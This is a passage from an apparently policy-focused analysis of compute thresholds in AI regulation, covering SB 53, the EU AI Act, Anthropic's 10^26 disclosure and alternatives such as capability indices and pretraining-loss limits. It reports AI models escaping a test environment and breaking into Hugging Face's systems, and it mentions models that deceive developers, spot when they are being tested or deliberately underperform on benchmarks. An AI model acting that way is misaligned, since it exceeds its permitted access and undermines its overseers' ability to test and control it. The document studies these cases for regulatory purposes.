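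Measurement error makes short delays especially hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The progress that Ho and colleagues measured after April 2024 is about 16 points a year on this scale. The interval spans about five months of progress, so a delay estimated from a single pair of models could easily be wrong by several months.

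At 16 points a year, the open models' seven-month delay is a gap of about 9.5 points, roughly what ten times more training compute would add by the earlier formula. A short delay can therefore mean a substantial difference in capability. Because progress sped up in 2024, the same delay also means a bigger gap than it did before.

These delays are measured against released models, but the leading companies have better models that they haven't released. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. The 6.9-point gap is about five months of progress at the same pace, so an open model seven months behind the best released model could be about a year behind the best internal one.

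### Anthropic's disclosure about 10^26

The open models show that developers can get close to the frontier with fewer than 10^25 training operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models at the frontier had been trained with fewer than 10^26, the American threshold.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer. These included some models that had advanced the frontier. He said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that AI systems doing algorithmic research could speed up progress even if training runs didn't grow much.

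Jared Kaplan made the same disclosure in his article on pretraining loss that day. According to 机器之心's paraphrase, he also said that pretraining loss reflects a model's real capability much better than total training compute does. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

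Kaplan's forecast is about a single training run, as are the thresholds in the state laws. A company could use enormous compute on experiments, find a more efficient method, and then train a frontier model below the threshold. If he is right, a company's total compute could remain a good indicator of who leads the field even as the compute used to train each model becomes a poor one.

Neither man gave a total for any particular model, so it is unclear which Claude models fall below the threshold. In the thread started by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Opus 5.5 may be above it, along with Mythos and Fable. He thinks some earlier versions of Opus are below it, probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

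Opus 5.5 was clearly a frontier model. On Anthropic's index, it beat Fable 5.1 and scored one point higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out that November. However, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones. If Opus 5.5 was below 10^26, the American threshold did not cover one of the best models in the world in September 2026. If Nesov is right that it was above, the models that advanced the frontier from below the threshold were probably older and weaker.

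The disclosure also shows how far wrong an informed outsider can be. Nesov had estimated the size and training data of the Opus 4 models partly from what Anthropic charges to run them. He revised his guess after the announcement:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
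| Operations, by the 6ND formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Changing two inputs by a factor of two or less cut the total fourfold and moved the models from above the American threshold to below it. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so the revised guess isn't independent evidence for it.

The totals apparently include post-training, as SB 53 requires, though the only evidence is the clarification that backslashN relayed. They may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic text or to train a teacher model. Nesov suspects Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from a Mythos model. If so, a low total for Opus would leave out some of the compute that produced its abilities.

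Anthropic's statement covers only released models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. Whether that duty applies to Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 depends on how much compute was used to train it, which the company hasn't disclosed.

European law probably still covers most of the models that the disclosure concerns. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for American law. McCandlish said that this threshold would cover more Claude models and might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. At least some Claude models must therefore lie between 10^25 and 10^26.

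Anthropic has an interest in the argument because the disclosure supports its policy proposal and makes the company look unusually efficient. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, and the proposal would bring more of its models under regulation. The statement is also specific enough that making it falsely would be risky for a company with regulators in several states. It is good evidence that some frontier models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though it doesn't show how many or how far below that line they were.

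### The Hugging Face incident

High test scores suggest that a model could cause harm. In 2026, OpenAI's models caused actual harm that California's law did not cover. They escaped a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

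California concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident under SB 53. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. This could mean either that the model was not above the compute threshold or that the incident did not fit the definition of a critical safety incident, since the law requires both.

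According to IT之家, McCandlish blamed the first condition, saying that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the law. He also said Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so he can't have checked OpenAI's compute himself.

The compute condition applies to each model separately, regardless of the developer's size and resources. OpenAI could count as a frontier developer because of one very large model and still have no duty to report an incident involving a smaller one.

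The definition of an incident would have been a serious obstacle even if the models were above the threshold. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | How the Hugging Face incident fits |
|---|---|
| Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | Poorly, since the law requires physical harm |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Only if it contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
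| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | There was a loss of control, but the law again requires physical harm |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Possibly, depending on what the models did; the law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception |

Only the last kind seems likely to fit. A break-in at a technology company would not normally injure anyone, and damage above $1 billion would be extraordinary. The models were also being tested when the incident began, so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied, although escaping into another company's systems goes well beyond what most tests are meant to produce.

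California returned to the problem in November 2026 with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The report's proposals include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. Wider reporting would help if the definition is too narrow, and standards for all companies would help if the law covers too few of them, but neither proposal shows which condition excluded the Hugging Face incident.

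The compute explanation therefore rests on McCandlish's statement, while the statute's wording gives a separate reason to think its definition would have excluded the incident anyway. The case may have failed both conditions, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 might not have created a duty to report. It is therefore not a clear example of a compute threshold missing a dangerous model.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the original one, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. But SB 1047 used the same compute threshold, so if the models fell below it, that bill would probably have missed them too. It did define a safety incident more broadly, to include a covered model acting on its own without a user's request, so Wiener's argument is much stronger if the current law's definition kept it from applying.

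An earlier draft of SB 53 might have handled compute better, since legislators had considered covering foundation models (general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks) below the threshold of 10^26 operations. They decided to exclude those models a year before the incident. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the exclusion as one of several ways legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents.

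Even when the reporting duty applies, outsiders may learn little from it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the Legislature's summary, so researchers can't simply compare reported incidents with the training compute of the models involved.

### Selection and missing figures

A single capable model trained below a threshold proves that its capabilities do not require that much compute. DeepSeek-V3 and the later open models prove this for 10^25, at least for capabilities that leading companies had reached some months before. Anthropic's disclosure shows the same for 10^26 with models that led the field, though it gives less detail.

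It is much harder to say how often this happens. The best-documented cases come from developers that publish their parameters and tokens. Most of these developers are Chinese companies with limited access to advanced chips, which gives them a strong reason to train efficiently. Efficient models also attract attention because they are surprising, while a large model that performs about as well as its compute would suggest does not. A list of known exceptions will therefore make compute look like a worse proxy than it is across all models.

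Secrecy may bias the picture in the other direction by hiding exceptions. Before December 2026, an outsider would have counted several Claude models as evidence for the proxy, since they were highly capable and public estimates put their training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Some of them were trained with less than that. Other companies may have similar models that outsiders can't identify.

No public case yet combines a reliable compute total below a legal threshold with a demonstrated act of serious harm. The open models' compute is known fairly well, but most of the evidence about them comes from exams. The Hugging Face incident was a real attack, but the models that carried it out have no published compute figure.

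The closest example is GLM 5.1, which beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the ten private hacking exercises mentioned earlier. If Zhipu built it on GLM-5, as the name suggests, its pretraining took about 7 × 10^24 operations. Running the same test on more open models, with more exercises, would show directly whether hacking ability is spreading below the European threshold.

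## Does a fixed threshold catch too many models or too few?

Some critics of fixed compute thresholds say the thresholds will soon cover hundreds of ordinary models, while others say dangerous models will fall below them. Both can be right because they define "dangerous model" differently.

Some people consider a model dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of capability. On this view, a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon is dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the fiftieth best. The American state laws come close to this view, since they define catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm. As algorithms improve, more models reach the dangerous level with less training compute than the threshold, so the threshold misses more dangerous models.

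Others think the danger comes from models near the frontier, which may have abilities that nobody has yet seen or prepared for. By the time a model is two years old, its users have found out much of what it can do and defenders have had time to adapt. The European definition of high-impact capabilities fits this view, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier and that, on this view, it should not catch.

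### Ten developers, three years apart

Suppose that ten developers each offer one current model and that a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Methods triple in efficiency each year, so by year 3 a given amount of compute achieves what took 27 times as much in year 0. Developer F's methods are six times as efficient as everyone else's, which would be unusual but plausible given the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers.

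All figures in the table are in units of 10^26 operations. Effective compute is in year-0 terms, so in year 0 it equals training compute.

| Developer | Training compute, year 0 | Training compute, year 3 | Effective compute, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 | 405 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 270 |
| C | 1.2 | 4 | 108 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 81 |
| E | 0.4 | 1.2 | 32 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.9 | 146 |
| G | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
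| H | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| I | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| J | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Suppose the fixed level of danger is an effective compute of 1, and "near the frontier" means at least a third of the best model's effective compute. In year 0, both definitions pick out A, B and C. These are also the three models above the law's threshold, so it catches no model wrongly and misses none.

In year 3, the law covers A to E. Under the fixed-level definition, every model except J is now dangerous, so the law misses F, G, H and I. Under the frontier definition, only A, B and F are dangerous, so the law misses F and needlessly covers C, D and E.

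| Meaning of danger | Over-inclusion, year 0 | Under-inclusion, year 0 | Over-inclusion, year 3 | Under-inclusion, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Near the frontier | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Both kinds of error have increased under the frontier definition. The three models caught needlessly were larger training runs, while the missed model, F, came from an unusually efficient developer. Raising the threshold to 5 × 10^26 would avoid catching those three but would still miss F. Under the fixed-level definition, the higher threshold would miss seven dangerous models instead of four.

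If A, B and C still offer their year-0 models in year 3, the law covers those too, though the best of them has less than 1% of the leader's effective compute. That raises the number of models covered needlessly from three to six under the frontier definition. The law is right to cover the old models if danger is judged by the fixed level, because they are as dangerous as before.

### Llama 3.1 405B, two years on

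Llama 3.1 405B shows how quickly this can happen. It is well above the European threshold, and in autumn 2024 Transformer put it in the same "wave" of capability as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.0.

DeepSeek-V3 overtook Llama within five months, and later open models have moved further ahead, all with much less pretraining compute. Even the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat Llama on graduate-level science questions with about one twenty-fifth of Llama's compute.

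The presumption that Llama has high-impact capabilities is out of date if those capabilities are defined relative to the frontier. If the standard is a fixed level of danger, later models don't affect whether Llama meets it. If Llama could help with a serious attack in 2024, it still can, and Meta cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. If it couldn't, the threshold was too broad from the start.

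### How many models are above the thresholds?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that, as of April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and two with more than 10^26. They forecast both totals for the end of 2028. A month later, Epoch AI used the same database of notable models to forecast the number above 10^26.

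| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals. Epoch AI's ranges run from a conservative scenario, in which investment stops growing once the data centres now under construction are finished, to an aggressive one, in which a computing cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030. The forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's central count grew at a steady rate between its two dates, it would be a little under 120 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval.

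Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI. They expect it to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Then they divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

Those proportions explain why the count speeds up. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of all training compute, and the next tenfold band down took 8.6%. The upper band therefore had about ten times as much compute, but each model in it also used about ten times as much, so the two bands held similar numbers of models. If that holds for every band, then:

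new models above the threshold each year ≈ n × log10(largest run / threshold)

Here n is the number of new models per band. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the top band is 14 to 16 a year, so n is about 15. Suppose the largest run of 2025 took 4 × 10^26 operations and the largest run quadruples every year. The formula then gives 24 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 51 in 2028. Over the four years it gives 150 above 10^25 and 90 above 10^26, fairly close to the published medians. Each year the largest run moves another 0.6 of a band above a fixed threshold, which adds about nine models to the yearly count.

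The same rule also gives a rough estimate of how many capable models a fixed threshold misses. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 now takes about 4 × 10^24. That gap is 1.4 bands wide, so about 21 new models a year could have the capability and still fall below the American threshold. This assumes that every developer uses up-to-date methods, which many don't.

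The forecasts are hard to check against 2026 because most leading developers keep secret the training totals needed for a reliable count. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably soon exceed 10^25. This fits the forecasts but is weak evidence for them, because estimates had already put about 30 models above that level a year earlier.

The central forecast for the 10^26 threshold may have been too high. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. But OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26. If other developers did the same, the number of models above the threshold at the start of 2027 may be closer to the conservative figure of 10 than to 30. Public estimates also tend to overstate the compute used for Anthropic's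 models, so a count based on those estimates could be too high.

The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number that a law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that European law wouldn't apply to a model available only in China, and may not apply to models released before August 2025. It is also unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. But companies that modify a covered model could also fall under the rules, and the forecast leaves them out. The database misses many models far behind the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 were notable enough to include. As the frontier advances, the database will also miss many models just above 10^25.

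These counts don't directly measure over-inclusion. If danger begins at a capability that all 165 models have, all of them should be covered. The forecasts are strong evidence of growing over-inclusion only if a model's danger depends on how close it is to the frontier.

### Do new dangers still appear first in the largest runs?

In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued that greater compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets every developer get more out of the compute it already has. They therefore expected those with the most compute to still reach new capabilities first, which is a reason to keep watching the largest training runs even as capabilities spread.

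If capability = k × ln(compute) + b and k = 0.168, a leader that trains with 10^27 operations is ahead of a follower that trains with 10^25 by 0.168 × ln(100), or about 0.77 units. That is roughly three quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better algorithms raise b by the same amount for both, so the gap stays the same. Without more compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level only when algorithmic efficiency has risen 100-fold, which takes 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year and 2.6 years if it grows sixfold each year.

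If the argument is right, a regulator who tests the largest models will see each new danger before it spreads and have time to prepare defences. Pilz, Heim and Brown accepted that dangerous capabilities would eventually become widely available. In their view, under-inclusion is less of a problem for the first model with a dangerous ability than for the later models that copy it or catch up with it.

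Transformer proposed a similar rule. Governments would set a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5, test every model above it, and raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous. Transformer deliberately left open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

The weak point is the assumption that the model trained with the most compute is also the most capable, which has often been false since late 2024.

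Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. It scores 138.7 on the public capability index. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index, which closely matches the public one for other models. Epoch AI's database lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so o1 probably took only a little over 4 × 10^25. The difference in scores is within the margin of error, but Grok 3 clearly had no capability lead to match its greater compute.

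OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both outperform GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute. The estimates given earlier imply that GPT-4.5 used more than 60 times as much as o3.

Transformer's rule would have worked poorly in these cases. If GPT-5 had followed OpenAI's earlier trend, it would have used about 10^27 operations of pretraining. A threshold only slightly below that would have missed the actual GPT-5, as well as o3.

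Other evidence supports the argument. Claude Mythos Preview, which brought the jump in hacking ability, was larger than its predecessors. The efficient open models reached high scores only months after a leading company's model had.

The exceptions also came from companies with very large compute budgets. OpenAI could develop o3 with relatively little training compute partly because it had spent billions of dollars on research compute. It is therefore more accurate to say that new capabilities usually appear first at the companies with the most compute, though not necessarily in their largest training runs. To catch them, a regulator has to examine models trained with far less compute than the largest run, at least 60 times less in the case of o3 and GPT-4.5.

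### The dispute over a federal threshold

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for federal legislation that would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the same limits and says that the rules should apply only to such developers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

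In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on November 30 that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models, so the rules could reach startups and independent developers with much weaker systems.

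Part of this dispute is about how much compute frontier models take. Sacks spoke before Anthropic's disclosure. If Anthropic's models are typical, many leading models exceed 10^25 by less than a factor of ten. Both statements could still be true, because Sacks may have been describing the largest models, while Anthropic was describing its usual ones. Published compute totals for each leading model would settle the question.

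By the earlier formula, even a hundredfold gap in compute corresponds to only about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the frontier has recently gained about 16 points a year. A model trained today with 10^25 operations and the best current methods would therefore be roughly 14 months behind one trained with 10^27. If the frontier is at 10^26, the gap is about seven months. Whether a model a year behind the frontier should be tested depends on which meaning of danger one uses.

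Anthropic's framework covers only large developers, and that limit matters more for startups than the compute figure does. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. Many startups could afford that, so Sacks's objection would be strong against a threshold of 10^25 alone. But the framework would exempt a startup with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, however much compute it used.

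It is less clear that the draft bill would work the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. That suggests the size limit carried over, but Cimino also said the draft left some things out.

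Sacks's "eventually" is partly justified even with the limit in place. The revenue figure would rise only with inflation, so more companies would pass it as the industry grew, including some with models far behind the frontier. The framework partly addresses this with a yearly review of the criteria. It also reduces the work on outdated models by requiring a new system card (a description of a model's abilities and risks) only for a model that is materially more capable in a dangerous area than the developer's earlier models, or has weaker safeguards.

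Exempting small developers also creates a gap. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft would override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. If the draft also kept the exemption for small developers, a small developer that trained a model above 10^26 operations would lose the reporting duties it has under SB 53, even though the federal threshold would be ten times lower.

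The trade-off is clearer with the ten invented developers. Suppose only A, B, C and F are large companies in year 3, and leave the old models aside.

| Rule in year 3 | Near the frontier: needless | Near the frontier: missed | Fixed level: needless | Fixed level: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26, all developers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Above 10^25, all developers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 10^25, large developers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

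Lowering the threshold for everyone catches nearly all the models that are dangerous by the fixed level, but it needlessly covers five models by the frontier definition, which is Sacks's complaint. Adding the size limit cuts those five to one, but it also exempts models D, E, G and H, which have all passed the fixed level of danger.

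## Can the threshold be corrected, or replaced by a better measure?

Most people on both sides of the debate accept that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Some want to change the number, and others want to measure something else or regulate developers by size. To correct the proxy, a proposal has to account for better algorithms, reinforcement learning (RL), run-time compute and distillation, using information a regulator can get. Ideally it works before training ends, while the developer can still tighten security or stop.

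| Proposal | Drift it corrects | Information it needs | Works before training ends? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials revise the number | Any kind they know about | Compute and capability of current models | Yes | They act late, or disagree about which way to move it |
| The number falls by formula | Better algorithms | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yes | Errors in the growth rate compound |
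| A tenth of the largest run | None of the four, only growth in training runs | The largest training total | Yes, if developers disclose it | The best model may not be the largest |
| Effective compute | Better algorithms, and RL if the estimate includes it | Each developer's efficiency | Yes, as a forecast | Developers grade themselves |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | All four | Access to the model and good tests | Only on partly trained versions | Weak tests make a model look safe |
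| Capability index | All four, if testers allow enough run-time compute | Scores on many benchmarks | Only on partly trained versions | A general score can hide a specific danger |
| Pretraining loss | Better algorithms for pretraining | Loss on a shared text | Yes | It misses RL and is easy to game |
| The developer's revenue or spending | Avoids all four for large developers | Company accounts | Yes | It misses small, capable firms |
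| A low compute threshold, then tests | All four, above the threshold | Compute totals, then access | The first stage does | Nobody tests models below the threshold |
| Designation below the threshold | All four | Evidence about a particular model | Rarely | Officials have to notice the model |
| Duties for every developer | All four | Reports from every developer | Standards do, incident reports don't | It covers many harmless models |

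### Revising the number

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission does so by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months, which is tolerable. Deciding to act has taken the Commission much longer, and the threshold hasn't changed since 2024.

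California's process has more steps. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, according to the Governor of California's announcement of the law (2025). The first report is due by January 1, 2027, so the process had not changed the law by early December 2026. The department can only advise, so the Legislature would have to pass a new law to make any change. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

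Legislators chose this slower route. An earlier draft let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency replace the bill's compute figures by regulation, with the old figures staying in force until it did, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

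SB 53, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, gives the department sensible criteria. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria and moderately on the third, while capability tests do badly on the first.

Even an official who updated the threshold promptly would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. In Europe, tens of models may soon pass 10^25, which is a reason to raise the threshold if danger means being near the frontier. In the United States, Anthropic wants to lower the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 because capable models fall below the current one. Revision can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides want the threshold to cover different models.

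SB 1047's cost test of $100 million shows how a correction can move the threshold in the wrong direction. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, policy analyst Dean Ball notes that such a test automatically raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same sum would buy 5.7 × 10^26 operations four years later. The higher threshold would spare ordinary models, but it would miss even more of the efficient ones.

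### A threshold that falls by formula

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses the opposite adjustment, lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. Each year, officials would divide the threshold by g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year.

This keeps the threshold at a fixed level of capability, and developers can calculate it before training. But g is hard to choose because the estimates described earlier range from below 2 to 9. If officials assume 3 and the true figure is 6, the threshold is eight times too high after three years, while the opposite mistake makes it eight times too low.

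A falling threshold also covers far more models than a fixed one. By the rule of about 15 new models per tenfold band of training compute, a fixed threshold gains about nine models a year as the largest runs quadruple. If the threshold also falls threefold each year, it gains about 16. Starting from 10^26 in October 2023, it would reach 10^23 in early 2030, or in autumn 2027 if it fell sixfold a year (g = 6). The Commission already treats 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so by then the threshold would cover nearly every general-purpose model.

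A corrected threshold could still miss some dangerous models. No single value of g fits both a company with the newest methods and one two years behind. A regulator also can't use g to work out how much a particular student model learned from its teacher, or how much run-time compute its users will buy.

### A threshold tied to the largest run

A regulator worried mainly about the frontier could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within that range, and that this number would change little through 2028 while the counts above fixed thresholds keep rising. The number stays stable because the range is always one band wide, and the rule is about 15 models per band.

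The rule can keep the count steady and still exclude a more capable model. If GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 4 × 10^26. OpenAI's o3, the more capable model, probably used less than 6 × 10^25, so it would fall below the threshold by a factor of more than six. Widening the range to a factor of 100 would include o3 but double the yearly count to about 30.

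The same thing could happen with the models of 2026. David Sacks said leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 operations. A tenth of that is 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26.

The ten invented developers from the previous section show the error. In year 3 the largest run is 15 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 1.5 × 10^26 and the rule covers A, B, C and D. Only A, B and F are near the frontier, so the rule covers C and D needlessly and misses F, whose model is more capable than either.

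A relative threshold is also awkward to administer. Developers keep their largest compute totals secret, so nobody can calculate the threshold unless a regulator collects the figures. One company's huge training run could also raise the threshold enough to release its competitors from their duties, even if the resulting model performed poorly.

Any threshold set in operations relies on totals that somebody can check. Cloud companies could help by reporting large runs, but Ball points out that a developer might split a run between three or four data centres and stay below the reporting level at each. The legal total would still cover the whole run, but the regulator would find it harder to confirm.

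### Effective compute

A threshold set in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, can stay fixed as methods improve. It can also be used to distinguish efficient developers from inefficient ones.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Developers have to compare each new model with the last one tested, because if they compare it only with the model just before it, two threefold increases produce a ninefold increase without triggering a test.

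A developer can estimate its own effective compute reasonably well, because it knows its training methods and can train small models to forecast how a large one will turn out. An outsider would have to accept the developer's figure for its efficiency gain. A developer that reported a threefold gain as twofold would lower its reported effective compute by a third. The figure also depends on how the developer measures the gain. Pretraining loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, while test scores may include the benefit of run-time compute.

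Effective compute adds little information once the model exists. Somebody has to measure the model's capability to find out how efficient the training was, and a regulator could use that measurement directly. Effective compute is therefore most useful as a forecast that a developer can use to schedule tests.

### Capability tests and indices

Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what the laws are about. A test of hacking skill doesn't depend on whether the skill came from pretraining, RL or another company's model. It can also account for run-time compute, if the testers let the model use enough of it.

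Capability tests can detect a dangerous ability only after a model has it. A developer can test saved copies during training, but by the time a test finds something dangerous, a dangerous model already exists and could be stolen. Testing every model thoroughly would also take a lot of expert work. To reduce that work, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, starts with simple tests of general ability. Only models that score above the thresholds on those tests go on to tests for specific hazards.

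Tests can also understate or overstate a model's danger. The AI Security Institute found that agents needed tens of millions of tokens to complete the hardest hacking tasks, so a test that allows far fewer could make a dangerous model seem safe. In the biology trial described earlier, models that helped novices a great deal on computer tests gave them no clear help in a laboratory. A newer problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects them to do so more often as pretraining improves.

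A capability index uses ordinary benchmarks, which are cheaper to run. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, explains that the index can score a model from any subset of its benchmarks, so developers don't all have to run the same tests. Anthropic used a version of the index in its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview.

An index could serve either meaning of danger. A law could cover every model above a fixed score, or every model within a certain distance of the best one. The second rule would cover an efficient developer like F, which a threshold tied to the largest training run misses.

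The error in an index appears small compared with the error in compute. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is almost 7 points wide, which by the earlier formula is equivalent to a 5.5-fold difference in training compute. Mertens and colleagues found that the gap between efficient and inefficient models was equivalent to a 41-fold difference. The two figures describe different things, so the comparison is rough, but the index seems clearly better than compute for judging the capability of a finished model.

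A benchmark index would still be hard to write into law. Its scores depend on which benchmarks it includes. The public index puts o3 at 146.8 and Anthropic's version puts it at 149, so a threshold of 148 would cover the model only under Anthropic's version. Somebody would also have to add harder benchmarks as models solved the old ones, without changing what a given score means. Developers could also train for the chosen benchmarks, or deliberately do badly on them.

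A general capability index can also miss a specific danger. A model that is unusually good at hacking but mediocre at everything else might score below the threshold. The index is a better proxy for general capability than training compute is, but inferring a specific danger from general capability is as uncertain as before.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. He expects new transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would stop at each limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

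This would rely on a proxy much more heavily than present laws do. Crossing 10^26 operations triggers paperwork and tests, while crossing Pachocki's limit would break a commitment to stop. The measure would have to be more accurate, because no later test would clear a harmless model that had crossed the limit.

The first limit may be close. OpenAI's model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. Loss would fall from there to 0.68–0.70 in about five or six months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, or in around three years at the rate from before February.

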